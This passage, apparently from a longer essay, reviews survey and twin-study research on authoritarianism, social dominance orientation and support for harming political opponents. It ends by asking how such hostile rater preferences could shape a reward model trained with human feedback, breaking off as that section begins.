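People who agree that a leader should crush evil can each decide who is evil. Fewer people agree when the question specifies what will happen and to whom. The table shows results from two PRRI surveys, one from September (PRRI, 2025) and one from December (*2025 AVA Wave 4 Survey*, 2026).

| Proposal, paraphrased | Survey | Agree or favour | Chose the strongest answer |
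|---|---|---|---|
| Strip citizens judged a threat to the country of their citizenship and deport them | December | 41% | 15% |
| Hold immigrants who are in the country illegally in internment camps until deportation | September | 37% | 14% |
| Have a leader who is willing to break some rules | September | 34% | 11% |
| Deport immigrants to foreign prisons without a court challenge | September | 32% | 11% |
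| "True American patriots" may have to use violence to save the country | December | 20% | 5% |
| Imprison a political opponent without trial, if the person is a clear danger | December | 12% | 5% |
| Push, shove or punch a political opponent | December | 6% | 3% |
| Kill a political opponent, if the person is a clear danger | December | 5% | 3% |
| Publish an opponent's address so that people will harass the family | December | 5% | 3% |

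The harsh proposals at the top have a lot of support, and more than one pollster has found it. Sonder, for example, found that 40% of voters would strip dangerous citizens of their citizenship. The government would carry out most of these measures, which may make them seem like law enforcement rather than hurting people. In one survey, 20% agreed that patriots might have to use violence, but only 5% said that killing a dangerous opponent was justified.

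The question format explains part of the drop. In the last four rows, people could answer that they neither agreed nor disagreed, and 17% did so about imprisonment and 10% about killing. The other questions had no such option, so some undecided people may have agreed.

The smallest figures are the least certain. The same 3% "completely agree" with punching, killing and harassment, and a few of these people may have been joking or clicking without reading. Other respondents may have hidden what they think. If the 5% figure is right, it means more than ten million American adults.

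The question about publishing an address is especially informative because the stated purpose of publishing it is to have the family harassed. A person could approve of killing a dangerous opponent as self-defence, but it is hard to see how harassing someone's children protects anybody.

PRRI also ran what was in effect a small experiment on support for keeping other groups down. It asked half the sample about policies that encourage more Americans to have children, and 41% were in favour. It asked the other half about encouraging only certain Americans to have children, to preserve the country's demographic makeup, and 10% were in favour. Most people who support the general policy apparently don't want it limited to certain Americans.

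People who score high on RWA are more open to violence than other people, but most of them don't endorse it. In September 2025, PRRI found that 38% of very high scorers agreed that patriots might have to resort to violence, compared with 5% of very low scorers.

### Dislike, contempt and ill will

None of the questions so far measures outgroup hostility directly, since most concern policies. Psychologists have several more direct measures.

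On a feeling thermometer, people rate how warmly they feel towards a group, usually from 0 to 100. Researchers often subtract the rating of the other group from the rating of one's own, which mixes up two different attitudes. A woman who gives her own party 90 and the other party 50 has the same 40-degree gap as a man who gives his own party 60 and the other 20, but she is fond of her own side and neutral about the other, whereas he is lukewarm about his own side and dislikes the other. Only the separate ratings distinguish them, and even a rating of 20 shows dislike, not a wish for harm. Asking which groups people would not want as neighbours, a standard question in the World Values Survey, doesn't show a wish for harm either, because someone can want to live far away from a group and still wish it well.

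Dehumanisation scales measure contempt. In one well-known version, people place groups along a row of silhouettes running from an ape-like ancestor to a modern human. In others, they say whether words such as "savage" fit a group. People who deny that a group is fully human probably care less about what happens to it, but they don't necessarily want it to suffer.

The Pell Center took the most direct approach, asking Democrats and Republicans in a questionnaire whether they were happy when bad things happened to members of the other party. Sonder gives no result for this question, but reports that on milder ones about a third of each party strongly agreed that the other side was dangerous, immoral or mean.

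Answers to direct questions still need careful interpretation. *Understanding Sadism* (Buhler, 2025) defines sadism as wanting there to be more suffering, even if only for people who supposedly deserve it. A spectator at a bullfight may be impressed by the display and indifferent to the bull, and a person who admits to having humiliated others "to keep them in line" may have wanted to control them more than to hurt them. A report of hurting people for enjoyment is harder to explain without sadism. Buhler cites surveys in which a substantial number of people agreed with such statements, but gives no percentages.

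The same distinction applies to the 37% who favour internment camps. One supporter may want immigration law enforced and regret the misery the camps cause. She would prefer a cheaper and kinder method if it worked as well. Another may want the misery and would be disappointed by the kinder method. Only the second has a hostile preference, but the survey counts both as supporters.

### Games that put a price on harm

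Experimenters can separate such people by asking them to divide money between their own group and another. In the simplest version, they choose between 10 for each group and 10 for their own group but 4 for the other. Giving the other group less costs them nothing, so the choice can't show how much they want that group to have less.

A better design makes people give something up, and lets them help their own group without hurting anyone. Suppose there are two groups of three players, and each player has a coin worth 2 to them. They can keep it or put it in a helping fund or a fighting fund. The numbers are illustrative.

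| What the player does with the coin | Player gets | Each teammate gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps it | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Puts it in the helping fund | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Puts it in the fighting fund | 1 | 1 | −1 |

A selfish player keeps the coin, while a player who cares about the team puts it in the helping fund, which costs the player 1 and gives the two teammates 1 each. The fighting fund does the same for the team but also makes the outsiders poorer, so the only reason to prefer it is to cause that loss, whether from ill will or to put one's own team ahead. Without the helping fund, loyal players would have to use the fighting fund to help their team, and an observer would easily mistake their loyalty for hatred.

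Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv used a game of this kind in *"In-Group Love" and "Out-Group Hate" as Motives for Individual Participation in Intergroup Conflict* (2008). Players who gave up money could have harmed the other group at no extra cost, but they put nearly all of it into the fund that helped their own group without harming the other. When teammates could talk before playing, they gave more to help each other but no more to harm the other group.

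This is good evidence that people can be loyal to a group without wishing others ill. It is weaker evidence about groups that are already enemies, because groups formed in a laboratory have no history of war, insult or competition for housing.

Results from other games are much darker. In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (2001), Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald let players spend their own money to destroy other players' money, and most did. Richer players lost more, and many of those who destroyed money, especially the disadvantaged ones, seemed to care whether the victim deserved the money. Research that Buhler quotes found that players also pay to retaliate, even against partners they know they will never meet again, when there is no future behaviour left to deter.

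How many people will pay to hurt others depends at least as much on the situation as on the people themselves. Few players in the group game harmed strangers merely for being on the other side, but most players in the money-burning game paid to harm somebody, often because that person's gains seemed undeserved.

The surveys suggest that in 2025 a third to a half of Americans agreed with various harsh statements, about one in eight agreed strongly and consistently enough to score very high on RWA, and about one in twenty approved of specific acts of violence or harassment against opponents. We can't estimate a comparable national figure for costly harm from the games, because their players were not a cross-section of the country.

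Unlike the players, the 100 raters in the example of the flats lose nothing by choosing the disparaging answer. A weak hostile preference is enough to decide their choice, so the survey figures may be a better guide to it than the games are. The disparaging answer also includes the conclusion that the families deserve the way they live, and this kind of belief seems to have made players in the money-burning game willing to do harm.

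## How stable are these attitudes, and why do people differ?

Adults who score higher than most on RWA or SDO this year will probably do so next year too, and with RWA the pattern largely holds even after 15 years. The population's average can still change, because everyone's scores can rise or fall together while their ranking stays much the same.

### Rank and average

Rank-order stability is how well people keep their position relative to one another between two measurements. Researchers usually report it as the correlation between the two sets of scores. The table gives invented SDO scores for five people on a first survey, with two possible results for the second.

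| | First survey | Second survey, if all rise | Second survey, if they swap places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingrid | 2.0 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Paul | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Mei | 3.1 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Colin | 3.9 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Stella | 5.2 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| Average | 3.4 | 4.2 | 3.4 |

If all five people's scores rise, by 0.8 on average, their ranking stays the same and the correlation is almost exactly 1. If they swap places instead, the correlation falls to −0.30 even though the average doesn't change.

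Suppose these five people rate the answers about the flats, and anyone who scores above 3.5 prefers the disparaging one. With the scores from the first survey, that answer loses by three votes to two. If all five scores rise, it wins by three to two, but the correlation doesn't show the change. If people swap places instead, it still loses by three to two, but Ingrid now votes for it and Colin doesn't.

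*Shaping the Development of Prejudice*, by Bratt, Sidanius and Sheehy-Skeffington, describes a similar result from Levin's 1996 study of Jewish Israelis. Participants answered half of the SDO statements while thinking about relations between Ashkenazi Jews and the lower-status Mizrahi Jews, and the Ashkenazi Jews scored higher. When the same participants answered the other half while thinking about Jews and Arabs, both Jewish groups' scores rose and became more alike. Yet people who scored higher than others on one half still tended to do so on the other. The correlation between the halves was 0.56, or 0.72 after adjusting for the shortness of each half.

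There is no agreed point at which a correlation counts as high. Bratt and colleagues point out that even a correlation of 0.50 leaves 75% of the variation in one set of scores unrelated to the other. If scores follow a bell curve, two-thirds of the people in the top half the first time are there again the second time when the correlation is 0.50. At 0.74, about three-quarters are, compared with half by chance alone.

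### Following the same people for years

The New Zealand Attitudes and Values Study has surveyed adults every year since 2009, measuring RWA and SDO with six statements each. *The influence of social dominance orientation and right-wing authoritarianism on environmentalism* (Stanley, Milfont and colleagues, 2019) reports correlations for the 2,041 people who answered every question in the first five waves. RWA scores correlated at 0.79 to 0.81 from one year to the next and at 0.77 over four years. SDO was less stable, at 0.66 to 0.69 from year to year and 0.58 over four years. These people were less than a tenth of the 22,966 in the study, so their attitudes may be more stable than most people's.

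The RWA figures are surprisingly high for such a short scale. Correcting them for measurement error using Cronbach's alpha would push some above 1, which is impossible. A likely explanation is that people react to particular statements in the same way every year. Someone who always objects to censoring magazines, whatever she thinks of the other statements, adds to the stability of the scores but not to alpha. Some of the stability may therefore come from opinions about censorship or the Bible rather than from a general attitude to authority.

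Longer scales also show high stability. *Authoritarianism as a personality trait* (Ludeke and Krueger, 2013) compared the scores of 540 twins from Minnesota who answered 30 RWA statements in the early 1990s and 15 similar ones in 2008 or 2009. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.74, about what psychologists expect of personality traits over ten years in people in their fifties. It was higher among people with at least 14 years of education (0.78) than among the rest (0.64). Younger adults' rankings relative to one another change more. Altemeyer retested former students 18 years after their first year at university and found a correlation of 0.59, while their average RWA score fell by roughly a third of a standard deviation.

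Ludeke and Krueger reject Duckitt and Sibley's view that right-wing authoritarianism is more a social attitude than a personality trait. They argue that personality traits also respond to circumstances. For example, people who succeed at work tend to become less prone to negative emotions, but that proneness still counts as a trait. The disagreement seems to be mostly about the word "trait", since both sides accept that scores can change.

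### Do the attitudes come before the prejudice?

In *Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Predict Annual Increases in Generalized Prejudice*, Osborne, Satherley and colleagues (2021) used ten waves of the New Zealand panel to test whether changes in RWA and SDO precede changes in prejudice. Their analyses included 23,383 to 47,217 members of the country's ethnic majority. People's rank order on RWA, SDO and generalised prejudice was highly stable from wave to wave.

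Stable differences between people make it hard to tell whether RWA or prejudice comes first. Suppose Mei's RWA averages 3 over the ten years and Colin's averages 5, and Colin is also more prejudiced. Comparing them doesn't show what would happen to Mei's prejudice if her RWA went up, because they may differ in many other ways, such as upbringing or religion.

The solution is to compare people with themselves. The researchers estimate each person's usual level of RWA, SDO and prejudice, then look at how far the person is above or below it each year. In simplified form, the equation for prejudice is:

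prejudice next year = a × prejudice this year + b × RWA this year + c × SDO this year

Each term measures how far a person is from their own usual level, so Colin always being higher than Mei doesn't affect b or c. If b is positive, after a year in which Mei's RWA is 3.5 instead of her usual 3, her prejudice tends to be above its usual level too. Osborne and colleagues found that rises in RWA and in SDO each preceded rises in prejudice within the same person. They found the same pattern for prejudice against Māori, Pacific Islanders and Asians separately, and for anti-minority beliefs.

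Departures from a person's usual level fade quickly. In *Ideological underpinnings of climate change beliefs*, Milfont, Sibley and Osborne applied this kind of model to 14 waves of the panel and found that only 16% to 19% of a departure in RWA or SDO carried over to the next year. Mei's extra half point would shrink to less than a tenth of a point by the next year. Much of the stability therefore comes from people returning to their own level. The effects on other beliefs can also be small. After a one-point rise in a person's SDO, belief in human-caused climate change fell by only about 0.05 points on a seven-point scale. People whose belief in climate change grew also tended to have lower SDO the next year, so the influence ran both ways.

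These results are better evidence of cause than a single survey, but they don't prove it. A frightening local crime could raise Mei's RWA this year and her prejudice the year after without either affecting the other. Which attitude better predicts the other may also depend on the time between surveys. Bratt and colleagues describe a study by Dhont, Van Hiel and Hewstone which found that, over three months, prejudice predicted later SDO more strongly (0.22) than SDO predicted later prejudice (0.09).

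### Age and generation

Across eleven waves of the New Zealand panel, with about 61,860 people, average RWA and SDO both rose with age through adulthood. Both also differed by generation, and the age and generation differences were larger for RWA. Kandler and colleagues take this to mean that circumstances affect RWA more than SDO. So although people's rank relative to others is more stable on RWA than on SDO, average RWA depends more on age and generation.

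Among the ethnic majority, prejudice declined in early adulthood and began to level off in middle age, while RWA and SDO drifted upwards. This is consistent with Osborne and colleagues' results, because other influences can reduce a young adult's prejudice even if a year of unusually high RWA tends to raise it.

Age and generation are hard to separate from the events of the time. A person's birth year and age determine the survey year, so researchers can't estimate the effects of all three without making an assumption. Events can outweigh age over a few years. Among the 2,041 people who answered every question, average SDO fell from 2.54 to 2.38 between 2009 and 2013, although they were all getting older. Averages can also shift briefly. *Examining change in social dominance and authoritarianism* (Zubielevitch, Sibley and Osborne, 2024) found that both attitudes dipped slightly during New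 Zealand's COVID-19 lockdown and then rebounded.

### Twins and their families

Colin usually scores higher than Mei, and twin studies try to divide such differences among genes, the surroundings that siblings share, and each person's own experiences. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of those that vary between people. If identical twins resemble each other more than fraternal twins do, researchers attribute the extra resemblance to genes, assuming that identical twins don't also have more similar surroundings.

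In the first round of the Minnesota study, RWA correlated at 0.67 between identical twins and 0.49 between fraternal twins. The simplest estimate of the genetic share is twice the gap between these correlations, which gives 2 × (0.67 − 0.49) = 0.36, or 36%. But couples tend to have similar attitudes, so fraternal twins share more of the relevant genes than this method assumes. Ludeke and Krueger adjusted for this and got 46%, with a margin of error from 26% to 67%.

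*Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems* gives estimates for both attitudes from Norwegian twins aged 56 to 71.

| Sample and attitude | Genes | Shared surroundings | Individual experience and measurement error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota, RWA, early 1990s | 46% | 22% | 32% |
| Minnesota, RWA, 2008–09 | 41% | 19% | 41% |
| Norway, RWA | 32% | 30% | 37% |
| Norway, SDO | 30% | 2% | 68% |

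The last column includes measurement error because chance answers make even identical twins look different. If half the variation in a scale's scores were chance, identical twins with exactly the same attitudes would correlate at only 0.50. An analyst who ignored this error would attribute half the differences between people to individual experience, when it accounts for none. Short scales tend to have more measurement error, so they make genes and families look less important than they are.

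Measurement error matters for the German study by Kandler and colleagues, which used four-statement scales. The study covered 5,089 people from 1,440 families, including twins, their parents and other siblings. After the researchers adjusted for measurement error, individual experience accounted for 14% of the differences in RWA and 37% of those in SDO. The total genetic contribution was similar for both attitudes.

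Including parents in a study helps separate what they pass on through their genes from what they pass on by raising their children. Kandler and colleagues found that parents influenced their children's RWA in both ways, but that their non-genetic influence on SDO was negligible. For RWA, the two influences often overlap. A devout couple may pass on genes that incline a child to obedience and also take the child to church every Sunday. This overlap accounted for about 17% of the differences in RWA. The researchers suggest that families have to agree about rules and religion to live together, whereas views about which groups should be on top matter more outside the home.

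These findings fit poorly with two theories about parenting. *The Authoritarian Personality* proposed that harsh parents produce authoritarian adults, and Duckitt later proposed that punitive parenting increases RWA and cold parenting increases SDO. Cold parenting should make twins who grew up together more alike in SDO, but the Norwegian researchers found almost no effect of shared environment. Parents do seem to influence RWA, though perhaps as much through churchgoing and example as through punishment.

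Twins also seem to influence each other. In the German study, surroundings that twins shared but their other siblings didn't had little effect on RWA at about 15, but a significant effect at about 21 and 27. The twins may have had the same friends or talked politics together. The researchers had expected genes to matter more with age, but found no significant difference between the age groups. They surveyed each group only once, so they can't tell whether the twins changed as they grew up or the older ones had always been different.

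Some results still conflict. An earlier German study found that, after adjustment for error, SDO was almost as similar in fraternal twins (0.62) as in identical twins (0.66), which suggests that genes have little influence. The evidence for a genetic contribution is therefore weaker for SDO than for RWA.

Twin studies can also help show whether education reduces authoritarianism. Petrova (2026), in *How a twin study untangled the surprising roots of authoritarian political beliefs*, reports on research by Nikolai Eftedal and colleagues with 1,284 Norwegian twins. More educated people scored lower on RWA, but 47% of the link came from surroundings that twins shared, and perhaps 25% from genes. Education itself probably explains at most the other 28%, which also includes the effects of anything else that both sent one twin to university and made that twin less authoritarian. The twins were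 aged 55 to 70, so the result may not apply to today's students.

### What heritability means

Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a particular population that is associated with differences in their genes. The Norwegian figure of 32% for RWA doesn't mean that 32% of any one person's authoritarianism is genetic, or that 32% can't change.

Suppose, for illustration, that the differences between people in a country total 100 units, of which 30 come from genes, 30 from upbringing and 40 from individual experience. Heritability is the genetic share, 30%. If every child then had the same upbringing, only 70 units would remain, and heritability would rise to 43% (30 out of 70) without any change in anybody's genes.

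Heritability also doesn't measure the average. If everyone in the five-person example had risen by exactly one point, the differences between them would have stayed the same, and so would the heritability. The New Zealanders whose SDO fell between 2009 and 2013 had the same genes throughout.

Genes can also affect these attitudes through surroundings that people could change. Kandler and colleagues give the example of young adults with conservative leanings who choose friends and news sources that reinforce those leanings. This counts as a genetic influence in twin studies, although different friends or news might weaken that influence.

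In Ludeke and Krueger's study of Minnesota twins, RWA was heritable and stable but still open to change. They estimated that genes accounted for 58% of its stability over 15 years. Changes in how people ranked relative to one another came mostly from their individual experiences, together with measurement error.

### What stability means for preference learning

Stable attitudes are easier for an AI system to predict. An assistant that learned how authoritarian its user was at 40 could make a decent guess about the same user at 55. A company that pools its raters' choices depends more on their average attitude, which can shift even if the raters stay in the same order from least to most authoritarian. If the company collected all its comparisons in one unusual year, its reward model could reflect attitudes the raters no longer held.

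It is sensible to give passing moods less weight, since someone who shouts at a chatbot after a bad day may not want it to remember. But a system that weighted all wants by their stability, on the theory that stable wants are closer to who a person really is, would give people's authoritarianism more influence than their willingness to make sacrifices for the environment, only because it lasts longer. In the New Zealand figures, RWA correlated at 0.77 over four years, compared with 0.56 for willingness to make those sacrifices.

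Stability doesn't make a want more authentic either. Colin may have wanted order enforced all his life because of his genes or what his parents taught him, neither of which he chose, or because he has never had a friend who disagreed. If he changed his mind at 50 after working alongside people he used to fear, the new attitude could be more his own than the old one, although a system trained on his past choices might treat it as an error. And if he wants the families to stay in the worst flats, having wanted it for 30 years doesn't give him a stronger claim to it.

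## What makes these attitudes rise or fall?

People keep roughly the same rank on RWA and SDO for years, but their scores still change. Psychologists have two main explanations. One is that people become more authoritarian when the world seems more dangerous to them. The other is that danger only brings out the authoritarianism they already have.

### The dual process model

The psychologist John Duckitt proposed the dual process model in 2001. It traces RWA and SDO to two different pictures of the world.

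| Step | Path to RWA | Path to SDO |
|---|---|---|
| Upbringing | Punitive | Cold |
| Personality | Conforming | Tough-minded |
| View of the world | Dangerous: bad people threaten the way good people live | A competitive jungle: everyone grabs what they can |
| Motive | Security and order | Power and superiority |
| Groups disliked | Those that seem to threaten order | Those that rank low or compete for rank |

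Current events mostly enter at the third step. Suppose two residents of the town, Harriet and Frank, both dislike the immigrant families in the worst flats. Harriet has been burgled, thinks the streets are getting worse and wants the police to be tough on newcomers. Frank thinks there will never be enough good flats and wants the families to lose out. If the model is right, safer streets should soften Harriet's attitude, and more housing should soften Frank's.

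The two motives can also lead people to target different victims. In *The Authoritarian Dynamic During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Hartman, Stocks and colleagues cite a 2008 finding by Thomsen, Green and Sidanius about people's willingness to help persecute immigrants. People high in RWA were more willing when the immigrants refused to adopt the majority's culture, while people high in SDO were more willing when the immigrants did adopt it. So if the families joined the local church and picked up the accent, Harriet might relax, but Frank might become more hostile because they were now competing with him.

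The evidence for the steps is uneven. The twin studies gave little support to the idea that cold parenting produces SDO. *From chaos to conviction* suggests that an unpredictable childhood might. In its four surveys of about 2,850 people, those who remembered an unpredictable childhood were more likely to see the world as competitive, and people who saw it that way scored higher on SDO. But the surveys relied on adults' memories, and people who see the world as competitive may remember their childhoods as more chaotic than they were.

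The link between worldviews and attitudes is much better established. The main evidence is a 2013 meta-analysis by Perry and colleagues, which pooled the results of 46 studies covering 12,939 people. According to *Community-level diversity decreases right-wing authoritarianism and social dominance orientation*, by Osborne, Lilly and colleagues, the meta-analysis found that RWA was over three times as strongly associated with seeing the world as dangerous as with seeing it as competitive. SDO showed the reverse, with the link to seeing the world as competitive nearly seven times as strong.

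Some of the link between RWA and seeing the world as dangerous may come from the wording of the questions. Marginal Revolution's *Do conservatives believe in a dangerous world?* (2022) quotes a study of 5,461 people, mostly Americans, which found that the usual scale emphasised dangers that worry conservatives, such as the decline of society, over those that worry liberals, such as injustice. With a more balanced scale, conservatives saw hardly more danger than liberals did. The study was about conservatism, not RWA, but RWA statements also contain many warnings about decline, so the same overlap could inflate RWA's correlation with the danger scale.

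The pattern also varies between countries. *The Role of Threats in the Support of System-Justifying Beliefs* tested in eight countries whether perceived threat went with RWA, SDO, conservatism and support for the economic system, and confirmed the link in 112 of 186 tests. In Russia, people who saw the world as competitive were less in favour of equality, as the model predicts, but people who saw it as dangerous were more in favour, which the model doesn't predict.

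### Does fear come before authoritarianism?

Perry and colleagues pooled studies that measured everything at once, so their results can't show which came first. Osborne and colleagues therefore surveyed 9,355 New Zealanders of European descent in 2013 and again a year later. Leaving out effects too small to distinguish from chance, their results amount to three equations:

RWA next year = 0.92 × RWA this year + 0.06 × danger this year

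SDO next year = 0.65 × SDO this year + 0.27 × competition this year

danger next year = 0.76 × danger this year + 0.09 × RWA this year + 0.13 × competition this year

"Danger" and "competition" mean how dangerous and how competitive a person thinks the world is. Seeing the world as competitive predicted a later rise in SDO, but SDO had no detectable effect on how competitive the world seemed. RWA and seeing the world as dangerous seemed to influence each other, with RWA's effect at least as large as the reverse. Sibley and colleagues had found the same two-way influence in 2007, in a study of 165 people over five months. For instance, Harriet's burglary might make her want tougher leaders, and listening to those leaders talk about crime might then frighten her more.

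These equations are weaker evidence of causation than the ten-wave study of prejudice, because they don't compare each person with their own usual level. The measures were also crude. Osborne and colleagues used only two statements for each worldview, and the answers within each pair correlated at about 0.3.

### Stenner's account

The political scientist Karen Stenner thinks that authoritarianism is an innate predisposition to be intolerant of difference. It is stronger in some people than in others, and it can lie dormant until something activates it. *The authoritarian dynamic* (2008) explains that the most important triggers are deep disagreement in public opinion and a general loss of confidence in political leaders. *Authoritarianism and political conflict* takes a similar view, and adds that people may experience changes such as immigration and shifting gender norms as threats to social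 cohesion. On this account, Harriet's burglary would matter less than a bitter national argument about who belongs in the country.

If fear creates authoritarianism, a frightening event should raise most people's scores. If threat instead activates an existing predisposition, the event should mainly affect people whose predisposition is already strong, widening the gap between their scores and everyone else's.

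Hartman and colleagues tested the second prediction in the first weeks of the pandemic, with surveys of 2,025 people in the United Kingdom and 1,041 in Ireland. They measured RWA, nationalism and anxiety about Covid on scales from 0 to 1. In the British survey, before adjusting for politics and background, the results for nationalism can be written as:

nationalism = constant + 0.19 × RWA − 0.16 × anxiety + 0.34 × RWA × anxiety

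Among people with no anxiety, someone with the highest possible RWA score would be 0.19 more nationalistic than someone with the lowest. Among the most anxious, the gap would be 0.19 + 0.34 = 0.53. The equation also implies that anxiety goes with less nationalism in people whose RWA is below about 0.47 and with more nationalism in people above that. The average British score was 0.51, so anxiety made almost no difference for a typical person, and looking only at the average would miss both patterns.

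Stenner's account predicts this pattern, although a virus isn't the kind of threat she emphasises. The evidence for it is only suggestive. Hartman and colleagues ran eight such tests, on nationalism and three opinions about immigrants in each country, and only three results remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. They also surveyed people only once, and people high in RWA were more anxious on average. SDO was not more strongly linked to nationalism or hostility to immigrants among more anxious people.

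By contrast, *Authoritarianism Beyond Disposition* (Schnelle, Baier and colleagues, 2021), a literature review, lists several studies in which threat raised authoritarianism most among people who had scored low. One explanation is that threat makes low scorers feel they have lost control of their lives, so they look to authority to restore it, whereas high scorers always expect threats and have less reason to change. The pattern may also be statistical. High scorers have less room to rise on a scale with a maximum, and people who scored low partly by chance will tend to score higher the next time, with or without a threat.

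Both sides could be right, because they often measure different things. Threat might raise the RWA scores of people who started low and also make people who started high more hostile to immigrants. But to test Stenner's account fairly, researchers need to measure the predisposition in a way that threat doesn't affect. An RWA scale isn't suitable if scores on it go up when people are frightened.

### Frightening people on purpose

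Experimenters can avoid some of these problems by controlling who is exposed to a threat. In *Experimentally induced changes in authoritarian submission as a response to threat* (2023), Winter, Riordan and colleagues recruited 301 Americans online in September 2021 and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group read a paragraph and some news headlines about Covid, another read about terrorism, and the third read a paragraph meant to be neutral. Everyone responded to half of a set of statements about authoritarian aggression, submission and conventionalism before reading, and to the other half immediately afterwards.

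The researchers estimate that submission rose by 0.10 in the Covid group and 0.09 in the terrorism group, compared with the neutral group. Both rises were around a fifteenth of the scores' standard deviation, which was about 1.5. The researchers conclude that threat can change submission within minutes but probably has no effect on aggression.

The evidence for both conclusions is thin. The analysis combined the new data with an expectation, based on the team's earlier research in New Zealand, that submission would rise by 0.10. With that expectation, the probability that submission rose was 99% for Covid and 98% for terrorism. Without it, the probabilities were 86% and 90%. When the analysis used no prior expectations, the probability that the terrorism headlines raised aggression was 87%, and the probability that they raised conventionalism was 95%, so the new data alone give little reason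 to single out submission.

The Covid result is especially doubtful. The Covid headlines did not make people more worried about the disease, perhaps because they were already very worried. The group's average submission score fell from 0.28 to 0.23, about as much as the neutral group's, and the estimated rise appears only after statistical adjustment for people's starting scores. The terrorism group's average rose from −0.21 to −0.13. Nobody measured either group again later, so the experiment can't show whether a change would last until the next day.

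Winter and colleagues also describe an experiment by Russo and colleagues that used descriptions of regional crime rates. People who perceived a high level of threat became more authoritarian than those who perceived a low level. This makes it more plausible that threat has some effect, but the experiment used a single overall score for authoritarianism, so it can't show which component changed.

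### The pandemic

*Left-wing support of authoritarian submission to protect against societal threat* (Winter, Jose and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,430 New Zealanders during the pandemic, a real threat that lasted longer than a headline in an experiment. At the time, a left-leaning government was using police roadblocks to control the virus. People on the left and the right both endorsed submission to authority. People on the right still scored higher, as usual, on the other two components of authoritarianism, aggression and conventionalism. So people on the left seem to have become more willing to obey without becoming as keen on punishment, although a single survey can't show how much they had changed.

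When the same researchers surveyed these people again seven months later, the threat had receded and submission had fallen. How much of this was authoritarianism is debatable. A person who disapproved of young people defying the authorities during a lockdown may only have wanted them not to infect their grandparents, and the researchers note that following official advice in a pandemic can be sound judgment. In the separate New Zealand panel, overall RWA fell slightly during lockdown. Total RWA could fall while submission rose if the other components fell by more, but the two surveys also used different questions and samples.

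*Changes in Dangerous and Competitive Worldviews During the Coronavirus Epidemic* (Syropoulos, Mah and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,600 people in the United States in April 2020 and August 2021. The average belief that the world is dangerous rose from 3.29 to 3.44 on a scale from 1 to 5, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The average belief that the world is competitive stayed the same. The rise was larger among conservatives, older people and viewers of Fox News. Those 16 months also included the murder of George Floyd, large protests, a disputed election and the attack on the Capitol, and the survey can't separate the effects of these events from those of the virus.

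A rise of that size would probably have little effect on RWA by itself. If the New Zealand equation applied to Americans and its coefficients were in standard deviations, a rise of 0.2 in perceived danger would increase RWA by only about 0.01 a year later. So large swings in authoritarianism either are rare or come mostly from something other than this general sense of danger. Stenner would attribute them to political conflict, which the scale barely covers.

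### Contact with other groups

If people dislike a group because they fear it, meeting its members might help. Osborne and colleagues cite a 2006 meta-analysis in which Pettigrew and Tropp found that contact reduces prejudice against ethnic minorities and other groups. In experiments and in studies that follow people over time, contact tends to come before the fall in prejudice. People may not need to have the contact themselves. Christ and colleagues found in 2014 that living among people who have good relations with other groups also reduces prejudice, apparently because tolerance becomes the local norm.

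Fewer studies test whether contact changes RWA and SDO as well as feelings towards particular groups. Osborne and colleagues compared 11,007 New Zealand-born people of European descent across 254 of the country's communities, where the share of residents born abroad ranged from 9% to 53%. After allowing for local income, unemployment and the size of the minority population, they found that people in communities with more immigrants saw the world as less dangerous and less competitive, and had correspondingly lower RWA and SDO.

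They call this an effect of diversity, but not all their results fit that explanation. After controlling for the share of immigrants, they found that people in communities with more ethnic minorities saw the world as more dangerous and more competitive. It is unclear why living near immigrants would reassure people while living near ethnic minorities would alarm them. The researchers also had no measure of contact, and tolerant people may simply choose to live among immigrants. The result for SDO was close to the threshold of statistical significance and weakened further when they controlled for age and education.

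The study is some evidence against the idea that living among immigrants activates authoritarianism. If it did, fear and RWA should be more closely related in communities with many immigrants, and they were not. But comparisons of European countries have found more hostility to immigrants where there are more of them. One possible reason for the difference is that national figures include many people who never meet an immigrant. The speed of change may also matter, since a town that gains a few families a year may react differently from one that gains hundreds. Diverse places also produce both unpleasant and friendly encounters, and both kinds seem to matter most for people who are already authoritarian.

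### Education and social norms

Schnelle and colleagues report that people who have been to university are consistently less authoritarian than those who have not. They suggest that education may train people to handle complicated ideas and rely less on stereotypes, give them practice in seeing other people's points of view, or change what they value. Education also tends to bring a secure job, which leaves people with less to fear. But in the Norwegian twin study, family background and genes accounted for most of the link, so university itself may reduce authoritarianism less than the gap suggests.

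Education might even make some people more authoritarian. Danny Osborne, one of the New Zealand researchers, raises this possibility in *Why Some People Follow Authoritarian Leaders*, an opinion piece in Scientific American. He cites an American study in which authoritarianism was more closely linked to conservatism among people who knew more about politics. But that finding doesn't show that knowledge made anybody more authoritarian, because well-informed people may just be better at working out which party suits the attitudes they already have.

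Osborne also suggests making use of authoritarians' respect for authority and norms. In Singapore, where the authorities endorse multiculturalism, people high in authoritarianism support cultural diversity. In Poland, they support banning hate speech against Muslims, people of African descent and sexual minorities, because such speech breaks social norms. These people may be as submissive as authoritarians elsewhere, but the rules they submit to are different.

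### Small shifts and stable ranks

Average scores can change even when people's relative scores are highly stable. In the New Zealand pandemic surveys, average submission fell as the threat passed, but people's submission scores seven months apart correlated at 0.79. For aggression, the correlation was 0.87.

Even small shifts can affect a vote. Suppose the attitude behind the disparaging answer about the flats follows a bell curve, and the 40 highest-scoring of 100 raters choose that answer. If everyone's score rose by a fifteenth of a standard deviation, as submission may have done in the 2023 experiment, about 43 would choose it. If everyone's score rose by a fifth, as perceived danger did in the United States, about 48 would. These illustrative figures assume that the attitude responds to events as much as those measures did.

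What authorities approve of could matter more than either shift. If the company told raters to reject answers that demean a minority, a rater like Harriet might do so conscientiously because she believes in following rules. Frank wants the families kept down whatever the rules say, so he might comply only when he thought someone was checking his work.

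## What happens to hostile preferences when a model is trained on human judgments?

Hostile raters can make a reward model favour disparaging answers even if they are well under half of the pool, because the result also depends on how the other raters choose.

### From raters to a chatbot

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a company trains a chatbot on raters' choices. Before training starts, the company has to decide whom to hire as raters, what to ask them and how to check their work.

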